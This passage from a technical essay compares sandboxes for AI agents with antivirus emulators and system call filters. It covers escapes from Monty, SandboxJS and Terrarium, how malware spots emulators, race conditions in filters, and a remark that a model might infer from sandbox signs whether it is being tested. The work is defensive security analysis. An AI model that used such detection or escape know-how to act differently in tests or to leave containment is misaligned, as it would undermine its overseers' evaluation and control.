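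Monty 0.0.16 fixed the collector by adding to its starting set every object that the unsafe code depends on. The developers also reviewed the other unsafe sections. Hewitt was confident that no memory-safety flaws remained, but noted that the collector's design still did not guarantee that it would find every object.

The contest also exposed a weakness outside the interpreter. The server's simulated file system kept files from one request to the next, so participants could read what others had written. One person wrote to the path of the secret file, and several others then read that text and thought they had won. Colvin, who had written the interface for file access, said that it "had such a bad interface that I misused it". Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE received $300 for reporting the weakness.

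The second round opened on 30 May with a $10,000 prize (Colvin, 2026, *Hack Monty 2*). Nobody escaped, and the only findings were crashes, problems with resource limits and differences from CPython (Pydantic, *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*). This is encouraging, since the first round had produced an escape within two days with a prize half as large. But Colvin had cautioned before the second round that 1.5 million requests do not cover the whole attack surface. A third round, offering up to $20,000, ran in August.

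Monty's compatibility with CPython had improved considerably by August, and Pydantic (2026) released version 1.7.0 on 24 November. The second round is therefore better evidence about the spring code than about the features added since.

### SandboxJS and Terrarium

SandboxJS is a library that runs untrusted JavaScript inside a JavaScript application. It lets sandboxed code use some of the host's own objects and checks each access. On 6 February 2026, the vulnerability database OSV published four flaws in SandboxJS, each with the maximum severity score of 10.0. Version 0.8.29 fixed all four.

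In OSV's *CVE-2026-25520* (2026), the library did not put a protective wrapper around functions' return values, so sandboxed code could obtain the host's function constructor, which turns text into running code outside the sandbox. In OSV's *CVE-2026-25586* (2026), sandboxed code could replace a method that the allowlist check relied on, which disabled the check. An attacker could then change the host's prototypes, with lasting effects on other sandboxes in the same application.

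OSV's *CVE-2026-25587* (2026) describes a built-in type that SandboxJS treated as safe even though sandboxed code could overwrite one of its methods. OSV's *CVE-2026-25641* (2026) describes a race condition, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. SandboxJS checked a property's name and then used it, but a hostile object could supply a different name the second time.

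OSV's *CVE-2026-25881* (2026), published three days later, describes a flaw that again let sandboxed code change the host's prototypes. OSV's *CVE-2026-26954* describes another that again exposed the function constructor and also scored 10.0. *@nyariv/sandboxjs*, a page on the library by the security company Corgea, lists 14 advisories, although some concern crashes or time limits rather than escapes. The repeated escapes suggest a problem with the design. If untrusted code handles the host's objects, the library has to guard every path from those objects to the rest of the application, and each repair closes only some of those paths.

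Terrarium, an open-source sandbox from the AI company Cohere, had a similar flaw despite a different design. Operators deploy Terrarium in a container, where it runs Python through Pyodide, a version of CPython compiled to WebAssembly for browsers and Node.js. The sandbox gave the code inside it an imitation of `document`, the object that represents a web page in a browser, presumably because some code depends on one.

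In *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026), CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, traces the flaw (CVE-2026-5752) to this imitation. The imitation was an ordinary host object linked to the host's prototypes, and sandboxed code could follow those links into Node.js. The attacker could then run commands with administrator rights inside the container, read its environment variables and contact other services on its network. The container still separated the attacker from the rest of the machine, but CERT/CC warned that escape from it was possible.

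The Hacker News (2026) reported that a fix was unlikely because Cohere no longer maintained the project, but CERT/CC's revised notice of 24 April lists version 1.0.1 as both the fix and the final release.

Lines of code can be a misleading measure of attack surface, as Terrarium shows. Pyodide contains an entire Python interpreter, but the escape from Terrarium depended on how Terrarium had created one small object and did not need a flaw in the interpreter.

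### In the language core or at the boundary?

An interpreter's language core parses and executes code and manages memory. Its boundary is the code that passes requests, data or objects between the sandbox and the host. Most of the flaws above were at the boundary.

| Sandbox | Location of the flaw | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Monty, first round | Core: memory management | Control of the Monty process |
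| Monty contest server | Boundary: simulated file system | Other participants' files |
| SandboxJS, four flaws | Boundary: access to host objects | Control of the host process |
| Terrarium | Boundary: imitation browser object | Administrator rights in the container |

Other reports from 2026 fit this pattern. Pydantic's older sandbox, MCP Run Python, also used Pyodide. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026), it left the connection between Python and the host's JavaScript unrestricted, so any script could modify the host's environment. Agenta, a platform for developing applications with language models, restricted the Python code users submitted but allowed numpy, a numerical package it considered safe. DevGuard's *PYSEC-2026-6* (2026) reports that numpy let users bypass the sandbox. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) explains that in vm2, another JavaScript sandbox, attackers could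 obtain the object representing the host process and then run commands on the host.

These flaws are not a random sample, and they don't show that language cores are safe. Where a flaw appears depends partly on the design. SandboxJS shares objects with its host, which makes the boundary between them long and complicated. Monty shares much less, but its developers had to write their own memory management, and the serious flaw was in that code.

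The cases also show a weakness of the simple risk model, which assumes that flaws are independent. The escape from Monty needed two flaws at once, and the flaws in SandboxJS seem to come largely from one design decision. When flaws share a cause, finding one is a reason to expect more.

For someone choosing which features to imitate, the boundary between the sandbox and the host probably deserves more attention than the size of the language. A new text function that works only on data inside the sandbox usually adds less risk than a live host object or a large package. In Monty's current design, scripts can use a host object only through a wrapper, which exposes no attributes or methods until the developer lists them. But Monty cannot make the host's functions safe. If the developer provides a function that reads any file by name, the agent can read any file that the application can.

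### Should the interpreter run inside the application?

The practical argument for an embedded interpreter is that it starts in microseconds and needs no extra infrastructure. Pydantic's *Monty* reports that getting a new sandbox and running a trivial calculation takes 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 195 milliseconds for a local Docker container and 1,500 for a remote sandboxing service. The comparison favours Monty because its worker process is already running, while the others start from nothing. Docker's fifth of a second may hardly matter if the model then takes several seconds to respond, but it adds up over thousands of short scripts.

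Another argument for Monty is security. A script in Monty starts with access to almost nothing, whereas an ordinary process starts with access to many things and the operator has to remove whatever it should not have. By default, the script can read the clock and get random numbers, but it has no operation for opening a network connection or starting a program. Most dangerous commands do not exist in Monty, so the developer does not have to predict them all.

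This protection depends on the interpreter working correctly. Prefect, a software company that uses Monty by default in one of its agent tools, helped pay for the second bounty round for that reason. In Colvin's announcement, Prefect said, "Embedded also means a sandbox escape is a host compromise."

Pydantic has since accepted much of this objection. Between May and August 2026, it moved Monty into a separate worker process, and its Python and JavaScript packages no longer offer a way to run the interpreter inside the application. Pydantic says in the package documentation that it can't make a Monty process fully crash-proof against hostile input. If a worker crashes or hangs, the application can now replace it and carry on. Workers also start with almost no environment variables, so keys stored in the application's environment aren't in a worker's memory for an attacker to find.

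The package documentation goes too far, however, when it tells users that "your process is never at risk". A separate process contains crashes well but is a weaker defence against a takeover. Pydantic's security page is more careful and states that Monty puts no container, system call filter or virtual machine around the worker. An attacker who controls a worker can run code on the same machine and could see later sessions until Monty replaces the worker, by default after 1,000 uses. Developers whose users do not trust one another can set that number to one. They can also run the workers on another machine, so that an attacker who escapes is not on the same machine as the application.

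An embedded interpreter is a reasonable choice for short scripts that transform data and call a few well-checked functions. It is harder to defend when the host process holds valuable keys, or when the agent needs so many features that the interpreter resembles a complete computer. Bashkit still runs Monty inside the host process, so a flaw like the one from April would give an attacker the application's rights.

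## What went wrong in antivirus and malware-analysis emulators?

Antivirus companies were putting emulators for hostile code inside programs with full rights over the computer long before anyone built sandboxes for AI agents. Some of these emulators had flaws that could have let a malicious file take over the machine it arrived on. Many also imitated a computer so badly that malware could detect them and do nothing harmful until the scan was over.

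### Why an antivirus program runs a suspect file

The fastest way to identify malware is to compare a file with known samples, for example by searching it for a characteristic sequence of bytes. Malware authors get around this by packing their programs. They compress or encrypt the harmful code and add a small routine that restores it in memory when the program starts. Every copy can then look different on disk, and the recognizable code appears only when the program runs.

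The industry responded by running unknown files in an emulator on the user's own computer to see what they did. Bulazel (2018), in the conference talk *Windows Offender*, dated this change to 15 or 20 years earlier. The emulator only has to run a program long enough for the packed code to unpack itself, or for the program to do something suspicious. It stops when it reaches a limit on time, number of instructions or memory.

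Researchers often study malware by running it on a complete copy of Windows in a virtual machine. Consumer antivirus products can't do this because of copyright and speed, as Blackthorne, Bulazel and colleagues (2016) explain in *AVLeak*, a study of four antivirus emulators. Instead, vendors write their own partial imitation of Windows on top of an often incomplete imitation of the processor.

### Inside Microsoft's engine

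Microsoft Defender Antivirus comes with Windows, and Bulazel estimated that it was running on more than half of all Windows 10 machines in 2018. A single library of about 11 MB does the scanning. It has 45,000 functions according to Bulazel's article *Inside the Emulator of Windows Defender*, although the talk gave 30,000.

The engine's processor emulator translates the suspect program, one block at a time, into an intermediate language and then into safe instructions that the real processor can run. It accepts several kinds of processor code, including the private instruction set of VMProtect, a tool that disguises how a program works. Each kind needs its own translator, and the one for ordinary PC programs has thousands of cases.

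A Windows program also calls the operating system's libraries to open files, read settings or start other programs, so the engine supplies imitations of those libraries. Simple functions run entirely inside the emulator. For instance, the function that looks up the computer's name returns a fixed piece of text. Many complicated functions do nothing except return a fixed value.

Functions that handle files or threads need more than this. Their versions in the imitation library use a special instruction that no real processor has, and the emulator responds by calling one of 119 functions in the engine itself. Those 119 functions are ordinary code that runs outside the emulated computer with all the engine's privileges. They form the same kind of boundary as the functions that an application gives to scripts in Monty.

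The emulated computer has about 1,500 files, thousands of entries in its registry (the Windows settings database) and a made-up list of running programs. Some of this is bait. One file is what the industry calls a goat, put there so that malware may give itself away by encrypting or infecting it. A registry entry suggests that the game World of Warcraft is installed, presumably because some malware looks for it.

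Attackers also write malware in JavaScript, so the engine has a separate interpreter for that.

### A JavaScript interpreter with full rights

In May 2017, Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero, a Google team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software, reported a flaw in this interpreter, now known as CVE-2017-0290. The interpreter treated a value as text without checking that it was text, a mistake called type confusion. An attacker could supply a different type of value and make the engine run code of the attacker's choice.

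The mistake was an ordinary one in an unusually exposed place. Exploit-DB's *Microsoft Security Essentials / SCEP (Microsoft Windows 8/8.1/10 / Windows Server)* (2017), which reproduces Project Zero's report, explains that Defender inspected every file as Windows wrote it to the disk. An attacker therefore only had to get a file written anywhere on the disk. Browsers do this when they save parts of the pages they visit, and mail programs do it when they store attachments that nobody has opened.

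Filtering out the hostile files on the network was impractical because Defender's engine ignores a file's name and identifies its type from the contents. The engine also unpacks nested archives to any depth, including rarely used formats. These features exist because malware authors use such methods to hide their work, so the coverage that helped Defender find malware also gave attackers more ways to reach the interpreter.

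Defender's engine ran without a sandbox as SYSTEM, an account with almost unlimited rights on a Windows machine. An attacker who takes over a browser usually needs a second flaw to gain such rights, because browsers such as Chrome run a page's JavaScript in a process that can do very little. But once the browser had saved the script to its cache, Defender might run it again with SYSTEM rights. Bulazel adds that the antivirus program would be unlikely to detect an attacker inside its own process.

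Microsoft (2017) published an advisory on 8 May that listed 12 groups of affected products, including the Exchange mail server, so this one flaw could have done a lot of damage. Microsoft rated exploitation as less likely and knew of no attacks that had used the flaw. The fix arrived through automatic updates, normally within 48 hours.

Bulazel spent about four months on Microsoft's JavaScript interpreter and came away with a fairly good opinion of it. Microsoft had left out the features that make modern JavaScript engines fast, apparently for security, and the attack surface was relatively small. This judgement dates from after Project Zero's reports, so it doesn't show what the code was like before. But it does suggest that a small interpreter is not enough if one mistake in it gives an attacker control of the whole machine.

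The flaw also seems to have been in a step that reported the script's behaviour to the malware detector. If so, a browser would not have needed the vulnerable code. Agent sandboxes that record or inspect every action also contain monitoring code, and hostile input reaches it just as easily.

### The functions behind the imitation

Ormandy also found that a suspect program could use the emulator's special instruction itself to call the engine's internal functions directly, including some for debugging and administration. One of these functions copied as many entries as the program specified into a table with room for 1,000, so a larger number overwrote other memory. Microsoft added a check on the number and restricted the special instruction to the emulator's own imitation libraries.

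Bulazel found that a suspect program could get around the restriction by calling the internal functions through those libraries with values it chose. Microsoft replied that the restriction was not a trust boundary and did not treat the finding as a vulnerability. That position is reasonable if every internal function can safely handle any value, but then the host's protection depends on all 119 of them.

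In June 2017, Google researcher Tavis Ormandy wrote a fuzzer, a program that tests software with large numbers of generated inputs, for the emulator in Microsoft's Malware Protection Engine. It immediately found memory corruption in the code that writes to the emulated file system, according to a report on Exploit-DB. Ormandy suspected that nobody had fuzzed this code before. Help Net Security's *Google researcher uncovers another RCE in Microsoft Malware Protection Engine* described the flaw, CVE-2017-8558, as critical because the emulator had the same rights and exposure as the engine's JavaScript interpreter.

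Bulazel later reproduced the crash by passing random values to an ordinary file function that should have cleaned up its input first. This took about 3.4 million calls, which a single computer made in about seven minutes at roughly 8,000 calls a second. Microsoft could have run the same test.

Outsiders found these flaws so late partly because Defender was hard to examine. Windows protects the antivirus process, so even an administrator can't attach the usual testing tools to it. Ormandy got around this by writing a program that loads the engine on Linux, where those tools work. Bulazel (2018) still needed more than nine months to study Defender, including about five on the Windows emulator. The protection makes sense against malware that tries to disable the antivirus program, but it also kept away people who would have reported flaws.

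*The 2017 Pwnie Nominee For Best Client-Side Bug* (Pwnie Awards, 2017) lists five of Project Zero's findings from that year, including flaws in the code that reads executable files, the emulator, and the JavaScript interpreter. Microsoft was not the only vendor with this problem. Blackthorne and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ormandy that demonstrated an escape from the emulator of ESET, a Slovak antivirus company, along with Ormandy's reports of flaws in other products.

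### What Microsoft had to split apart

In October 2018, about 17 months after CVE-2017-0290, Microsoft announced that Defender could run in a sandbox. Stevens (2018) wrote in *Windows Defender's Sandbox* that this was needed because a large amount of code read untrusted files with high privileges.

Microsoft split the antivirus program into two processes, because a fully sandboxed program could not have read every file on the computer or removed malware from protected places. One process now has few rights and does the most dangerous work, such as unpacking archives and scanning their contents. The other keeps full rights, fetches the data and acts on the results.

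Most of the difficulty was in getting file data to the sandboxed process. Microsoft let the process request pieces of a file as it needed them. Sending every file in full would have been slow, since the engine often needs only a small part, and direct access to the open file would in many cases have given the sandbox significant extra rights. Microsoft tried to keep the requests few and to make them when the computer was already waiting for the disk.

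Both processes also need the large collection of malware signatures, so they share one copy in memory that neither can change while running. The sandboxed process's own activity must not trigger new scans, or the two processes could end up waiting for each other.

To disinfect a program, Defender tries to restore the file to its state before the infection. Microsoft kept this step in the privileged process because an attacker who had taken over the sandbox might otherwise use it to alter programs at will. Such an attacker can presumably still report malware as harmless, since the reports come from the process the attacker controls, but that is much less harmful than taking over the whole machine.

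Microsoft said at the time that it had seen no real attacks aimed at Defender. It was also considering running several sandboxed processes, assigning files to them at random and replacing the processes often, similar to Monty's disposable workers. Microsoft's current documentation, which covers Windows 11, still describes the sandbox as something Defender "can" use and administrators enable. It is therefore doubtful that most Windows computers use it, eight years after the announcement.

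### Emulators that malware could recognise

Attackers often don't need to break an emulator, because malware that detects one can avoid doing anything malicious until the scan ends.

Vendors had some protection because their emulators revealed little to outsiders, since an antivirus program normally reports only the name of any malware it finds. Earlier researchers had used these reports to answer yes-or-no questions about the emulator. Their test program would release a known piece of malware if, say, a certain file existed in the emulator, so an alarm meant the file existed.

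Blackthorne and colleagues sped up the method by using malware names as an alphabet. They assigned a different known malware sample to each of the 256 possible byte values and encrypted the samples so the antivirus program would not detect them beforehand. The test program read a detail of the emulated computer, such as the user name, and released the matching sample for each character. The malware names in the antivirus report then spelled out that detail. One scan could reveal 1 to 30 characters, depending on the product, which was at least ten times as fast as earlier methods.

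Researchers tested the emulators of Kaspersky, Bitdefender, AVG and VBA and found hundreds of clues that a program could use to tell it was being emulated. Three of the four gave every suspect program the same name, and all four used a fixed name for the computer. AVG's emulated processor identified itself as an Intel product in one place and an AMD product in another. The emulators imitated clocks and network connections especially poorly.

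| Environment | Measured length of a one-second pause | Response to an invalid web address |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 1 second, or about 15 ms more | Success |
| Bitdefender | About 150,000 seconds | Success |
| AVG | Exactly 1 second | Success |
| VBA | About 500 seconds | Failure |
| Real Windows, in a virtual machine without internet | 1 second and 14 to 16 ms | Failure |

Bitdefender's emulated clock jumped ahead by almost 42 hours during a one-second pause. AVG's clock advanced by exactly one second every time, which is also suspicious because a real computer takes a little extra time to put a program to sleep and wake it.

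Blackthorne and colleagues then wrote 20 programs that checked for such clues before installing malware. None of the 20 set off an alarm during emulation, and all of them installed their malware on a real system. This was the best case for an attacker, because the researchers had already studied the same emulators and had disconnected the test computer from the internet, so the vendors' online services could not help.

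Real attackers appear to have done the same. EvilBunny, an advanced spying program, stopped if its file had the name that Bitdefender's emulator gave to suspect files. Researchers had seen this check before but had not known which product it targeted. Another file, on a Thai school's website, contained more than 1,300 fragments of code specific to AVG's emulator. More broadly, a study by the security company Lastline found some evasive behaviour in over 80% of malware from the second half of 2015.

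Low fidelity did harm in practice, while the documented escapes came from researchers. The escapes still matter because a single successful attack could have affected an enormous number of machines. But a vendor that looked only at actual incidents would have had good reason to work on better imitation, which meant adding more code that ran with full rights.

### The cost of a perfect imitation

Vendors could have removed some of the clues with almost no effort. Kaspersky already chose a random program name for each scan, and other vendors could have done the same. It is harder to say how far such repairs can go, a question that came up earlier for virtual machines.

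In 2007, Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues argued in *Compatibility is Not Transparency* that a program written to detect virtual machines could always distinguish one from real hardware. A virtual machine is compatible if ordinary software works on it. Transparency is far more demanding, because it requires that no software can tell the difference. VMware's virtual machines, for example, always imitated the same old Intel chipset, so a program could find two AMD processors and 8 GB of memory on an Intel motherboard from the 1990s. Windows ran without difficulty on this combination, which no real computer could have.

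A monitor could imitate newer devices, but that would require writing and maintaining far more code. Garfinkel and colleagues point out that bugs and omissions in the new code would also give malware clues to the monitor's presence. Flaws in virtual devices can also let an attacker escape, so the extra code can reduce both fidelity and security.

Timing is harder still. Suppose a program runs two loops side by side, one repeating an instruction that the processor handles alone and the other repeating an instruction that the monitor has to handle. The second loop falls further behind in a virtual machine than on real hardware, and the program can detect this without a clock. To hide every such difference, the monitor would have to simulate the timing of the entire computer.

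Garfinkel and colleagues estimate that a simulator slows a program by about 10 times if it reproduces only the logic correctly, and by about 25,000 times if it also reproduces the timing. At the slower rate, a one-second task takes almost seven hours. A program with network access can detect the delay by getting the time from another computer. Imitating the local clock more precisely takes the monitor longer, which makes the delay easier to detect.

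They were not very worried, however, because they expected businesses to move so much of their work to virtual machines that malware which avoided them would miss many of its targets. This argument is persuasive for virtual machines, but it doesn't apply to antivirus emulators, because nobody keeps valuable data in them.

### How often does an emulated processor get it wrong?

AVLeak looked for differences where the researchers expected them. *Path-exploration lifting* (Martignoni, McCamant and colleagues, 2012) searched for them systematically in processor emulators, and its method is useful for anyone measuring a mediator's fidelity.

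They started from Bochs, a slow emulator with a reputation for accuracy. A technique called symbolic execution runs a program with unknowns in place of numbers and records the condition for each branch. Take an emulated subtraction, a − c, that branches on whether a is less than c and on whether the result is zero. For the path where neither is true, the conditions are:

a ≥ c and a − c ≠ 0

A solver finds numbers, such as a = 5 and c = 3, that satisfy the conditions for a path, and these become a test. Repeating this for every path gives tests that cover everything Bochs does with the instruction. The researchers could then run the same tests on QEMU, a faster emulator, and on a real processor, and compare the resulting memory and register contents.

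The method produced about 610,000 tests, which covered every path for about 95% of the instructions. *Path-exploration lifting* reports thousands of differences. The causes included missing security checks and instructions that failed halfway but left some of their changes in place. The tests deliberately target rare cases, so these figures don't mean that ordinary programs often go wrong in QEMU, but a hostile program can target the same cases.

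The method may also fail to test for a check that Bochs itself lacks, because no path leads to it. *Fast PokeEMU* (Yan and McCamant, 2018) added random inputs for this reason. The original tests were also slow because each had to start a new virtual machine, so *Fast PokeEMU* joined many tests into one program.

Joining tests can hide errors. Suppose one instruction should give 20 but gives 21, and the next shifts the result right by two binary places, which divides it by four and drops the remainder. Both 20 and 21 become 5, and the mistake disappears. Yan and McCamant borrowed a remedy from cryptography. They keep two values, L and R, and after each test f they replace them as follows:

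(L, R) → (R, L ⊕ f(R))

The symbol ⊕ means bitwise XOR, which can be undone by applying it again with the same value. No step loses information, so a single wrong result always changes the final values, and several wrong results are very unlikely to cancel out. The combined tests ran much faster and still found most of the same differences.

A comparison between an emulated shell and real bash could also use generated tests of this kind, because commands recorded from agents' ordinary sessions would probably miss many rare cases.

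### Are agent sandboxes in the same position?

Defender's engine and an emulated shell such as *just-bash* both interpret hostile input inside a component that the host trusts. Microsoft and Pydantic both addressed this by moving the interpreter into a separate process.

Developers can restrict an agent sandbox's privileges more easily than an antivirus program's. An antivirus program needs access to every file, so some part of it must always have high privileges. An agent that works on one project needs access to that project and little else, so there is seldom a good reason to give its mediator more.

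Antivirus emulators and agent sandboxes serve different purposes, which limits the comparison. An antivirus emulator only has to determine whether a program is malicious, and everything else it produces can be thrown away. A downloaded file can be nonsense and the clock can be wrong by two days, as long as the emulator still detects malware. Microsoft could therefore reduce the attack surface by replacing many complicated functions with ones that return a fixed answer. In an agent's sandbox, each fixed answer could cause a silent error, so giving up fidelity to reduce the attack surface does much more harm.

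Refusals, on the other hand, are safer in agent sandboxes than in antivirus emulators. Blackthorne and colleagues found many functions that made the emulator abandon its analysis. If the antivirus program then lets the file through, malware can get past the scan by calling any unsupported function. When an agent's sandbox refuses an unsupported command, nothing happens on the host. The agent may fail at its task, but the gap in coverage hasn't helped an attacker.

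An antivirus emulator also discards its virtual files after each scan, whereas an agent's files are usually the purpose of its work. Defender's nearest equivalent to saving those files is disinfection, which changes a real file based on what the engine found in hostile data. An agent sandbox has a similar step if it keeps the agent's changes separate and later copies them into the real project. The copying code may be only a few lines long, but it has the developer's permissions and handles files that an attacker may have prepared, so it needs the same care that Microsoft gave to disinfection.

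Anyone could reach Defender's engine by sending an email, but an outsider can reach an agent's sandbox only through something the agent reads or runs. However, malware gets only one short run in an antivirus emulator, without a real network connection, and its author normally learns only whether it set off an alarm, whereas an agent sees the result of every command and can adjust the next one.

Hiding the sandbox from the agent matters to a safety evaluator, for much the same reason as it matters to an antivirus vendor, but not to a developer who uses an agent for ordinary work. Garfinkel and colleagues' argument about virtual machines is encouraging for evaluators. Agents do much of their real work in containers and virtual machines, so a model can infer little from signs of a sandbox about whether it is in a test. An evaluator can therefore use the same sandbox as real deployments, with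 the same defects, and spend the effort on making the files and the task believable.

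## What did early system call filters get wrong?

An emulator has to reproduce everything a program requests. In the 1990s, researchers tried leaving that work to the real kernel and only deciding whether each system call could proceed. They called this system call interposition, and the tools are often called filters. A filter must still correctly model what the kernel will do with each call, and early filters often got this wrong.

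MIT's *Lecture 7* (2025), notes for an operating systems course, explains why filters were attractive. Unix permissions protect users from one another, but they don't protect a user's files from the user's own programs. If a browser opens a malicious downloaded document in a viewer, the document could make the viewer change other files. A filter can prevent this without changes to the viewer. An agent that runs commands with a developer's permissions poses the same problem.

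### How Janus screened a call

The first filter of this kind, Janus, dates from 1996, and several others copied its design. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes five kinds of mistakes that Janus's developers made over several rewrites.

When a program under Janus tries to open a file, a small kernel module suspends the program and notifies a monitor, an ordinary process that holds the policy. The monitor fetches the details of the call and sends the module a decision to allow or deny it. If the monitor allows the call, the kernel carries it out. Otherwise the program gets an error. Janus doesn't check later reads and writes, because it has already approved opening the file.

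Unlike a seccomp filter, Janus also looked up file names, which allowed more useful rules. But as MIT points out, whether the path `a/b/c` is safe depends on what `a` and `a/b` are at that moment. Janus therefore needed either the kernel's own records or a copy of them.

### Wrong copies and overlooked routes

Janus at first kept its own copies of kernel state, and some were wrong. For example, one policy let a web server accept connections over TCP but not UDP. The kernel identifies each open file or connection by a number called a descriptor, and Janus recorded the protocol when a program created the descriptor. But a program can make an existing descriptor refer to a different connection, and Janus did not track every call that does this, so it could have TCP recorded for a descriptor that now referred to a UDP connection.

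Experienced Unix programmers wrote this code, yet neither they nor several later readers noticed the mistake for years. The fix was to query the kernel instead. Janus also used its own code to work out which file a path referred to, and it overlooked that the same path can refer to different files for different processes. Calling the kernel's function instead fixed this and made the policy code several hundred lines shorter. Both mistakes came from low fidelity, because Janus contained a small, faulty imitation of the kernel, which a filter is supposed to make unnecessary.

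Janus's developers also found indirect routes to resources. A program that is not allowed to open files can still create one by crashing, because Unix may save its memory to disk. Two programs can also pass open files to each other, so one that can read private data but has no network access could pass a file to one with network access. A background service might also read a file for any program that requests it. These problems arise because the interface is so large that a filter can be right about every call it checks and still miss a route it does not check.

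### Check, change and use

In a race condition, the filter decides correctly, but the situation changes before the kernel acts on the decision. Suppose a policy lets a program write to some files and not others.

| Step | What happens | What the name refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Check | The monitor looks up the name and approves the call | A permitted file |
| Change | Another process makes the name refer to something else | A forbidden file |
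| Use | The kernel looks up the name again and opens the file | A forbidden file |

The kernel has suspended the caller, but other processes and threads (parts of one program that run at the same time and share its memory) are still running. They may be able to rewrite the name in shared memory, replace part of the path with a symbolic link, move a folder, or change the folder the path starts from.

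Janus copied each name into the kernel before checking it, so that the name could not change in memory. The copying made up about a quarter of the kernel module's code, but it did not protect against changes to links in the file system. Janus also refused to run programs with several threads.

Race conditions result from both low fidelity and a large interface. The monitor's picture is accurate when it checks a call but out of date by the time the kernel executes it, and Unix gives one process many ways to change what another's call refers to.

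### Forbidding too little, or the wrong thing

Garfinkel also describes several failed attempts to prevent symbolic link races by forbidding parts of the interface. Refusing to create links to forbidden files was not enough, because unsafe links might already exist. Forbidding programs from creating or renaming links also failed, because a program could still rename a folder that contained one. Linux had an option to refuse links when opening a file, but it covered only the last part of the path.

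The cause is again a large interface, because each rule worked for the call it covered but other calls could undo its effect. Stricter rules also reduce fidelity, since ordinary programs use links. Linux now has a call, openat2, that can refuse links anywhere in a path. Programs that need links still can't use this option, but the filter's developers no longer have to assemble the rule from separate parts.

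Refusing a call can even make a program less secure. Some programs start with administrator rights and give them up once they no longer need them. If a filter refuses the call that gives up these rights, and the program doesn't check whether the call worked, it keeps running with full rights. Garfinkel quickly found several common FreeBSD background programs with this weakness. On Solaris, the tracing interface could report a refusal only as an interrupted call, so some programs retried the call forever.

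This is a problem of low fidelity, because the program gets a response that its developers did not expect from a real system. The remedy is to allow calls that reduce a program's rights, or to stop the program. For other calls, Garfinkel prefers to give the program a private copy of the resource, which it can change without affecting anything else.

### Systrace replaces the names

*Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* (Provos, 2003) presented Systrace, a filter designed to avoid several of these pitfalls. Before checking a call, Systrace converts each file name into a full path without links. It then replaces the name the program supplied with this path, so the kernel should act on exactly what Systrace checked. The kernel also refuses to follow links during the call, because part of the path could become a link after the conversion.

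Systrace's policies can specify which error a program receives, such as "no such file", so that a refusal looks more like an ordinary failure, but this doesn't help if the program ignores errors.

Systrace can generate a first policy by recording the system calls a program makes in normal use. An internet provider in Ann Arbor used it for more than 200 users and about 250 applications. The policies allowed each application an average of 71 different system calls out of several hundred, which greatly reduced the part of the kernel an attacker could reach.

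Converting names takes time. A test that unpacked and compiled software took 31% longer under Systrace, and the number of system calls rose from about 137,000 to 726,000. Compressing a 5 MB file, which needs few calls, took almost no extra time.

Provos wrote that replacing the arguments made evasion impossible. His design called for keeping the replacements in a read-only kernel buffer. Four years later, Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* described Systrace as putting them in a reserved part of the program's own memory. Threads share that memory, and Watson found that on OpenBSD even separate processes could gain access to it.

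### Which tools had races in 2007

Watson attacked two tools built on Systrace, along with filters for two other frameworks, GSWTK and CerbNG. Sixteen of the 23 GSWTK filters available for Unix had at least one flaw of this kind.

Some of the affected tools controlled access to files or the network, and one was supposed to confine programs that ran with administrator rights. Others encrypted files, detected intrusions or logged users' commands. An attacker could defeat a logging tool by making it record a different command from the one the kernel ran, without needing to get a forbidden call approved. Replacing arguments created another opportunity, since an attacker could change the safe value after the filter had put it in place.

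Some filters had no flaws, including those that used only the call's number or the kernel's own record of the user's identity. The filter and the kernel read the call's number from the same copy, so nobody can change it between the filter's check and the kernel's use. Seccomp filters have the same protection.

Watson's race attacks succeeded every time. In GSWTK, the interval between check and use was often 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, or about 2 to 5 microseconds on the test machine. In the version of Sudo that logged commands through Systrace, it was over 430,000 cycles, or about 134 microseconds, but the longer interval did not make the attacks measurably easier. Computers with a single processor were also vulnerable, because the kernel sometimes has to wait for the disk in the middle of a call.

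Early system call filters were small but still vulnerable, because they could not stop the relevant data from changing while the kernel finished the call. They had seemed to meet the long-standing goal among security engineers of a tamper-proof monitor that checks every request and is simple enough to analyse.

### Ostia obtains the resource itself

*Ostia* (Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum, 2004) proposed a different division of labour, in which the sandboxed program can't open files or create network connections itself. A library in the program turns each such call into a message to a trusted helper process. (The paper calls the helper an "agent", but it is an ordinary program.) If the policy allows the request, the helper opens the file and sends back a descriptor, which the program uses to read and write directly.

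With a filter, the monitor reads the file name, and then the kernel reads it again from memory that may have changed. Ostia's helper copies the request into its own memory once, then checks and acts on that copy. If the program changes its original afterwards, neither step is affected. The descriptor the helper returns refers to the open file itself, so later renames don't change which file the program has.

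The helper still has to find the file in a file system that others can change. A careful program can do this safely, for example by moving through the path one folder at a time and checking each link before following it. In Ostia, only the helper has to take these precautions, whereas a filter can't rely on them because it doesn't control how the sandboxed program opens files.

Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum compared Ostia with the rewritten Janus.

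| | Janus | Ostia |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted code in the kernel | 1,400 lines | 200 lines |
| Trusted code outside the kernel | 3,000 lines | 3,200 lines |
| Programs with several threads | Not supported | Supported |
| Time to open a file (normally 4 microseconds) | 20 microseconds | 31 microseconds |
| Extra time to build a small program | 8% | 25% |
| Extra time to serve web pages | 0.2% | 0.5% |

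Ostia supported more programs than Janus with much less code in the kernel, where a flaw can expose the whole system. A flaw in the helper would usually defeat only the sandbox. The library inside the sandboxed program contains another 1,000 lines, but the protection doesn't depend on them. So Ostia improved fidelity and reduced the most dangerous part of the attack surface. Its main drawback was that it ran more slowly.

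Ostia's helper still has to copy some of the kernel's behaviour, such as keeping a record of the program's current folder and user identity. But it uses the same record to check a request and to carry it out, so a mistake in that record should be more likely to give the program a wrong result than to let it escape.

Watson instead favoured putting the checks inside the kernel, at the point where it uses each resource. The kernel can then lock the resource so that it doesn't change between check and use. Linux, Windows and macOS now have sandboxing features in the kernel. The drawback is that more code runs with full privileges. SubDomain, an early example that restricted access to files, added 4,500 lines to the kernel.

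### How far do these problems persist?

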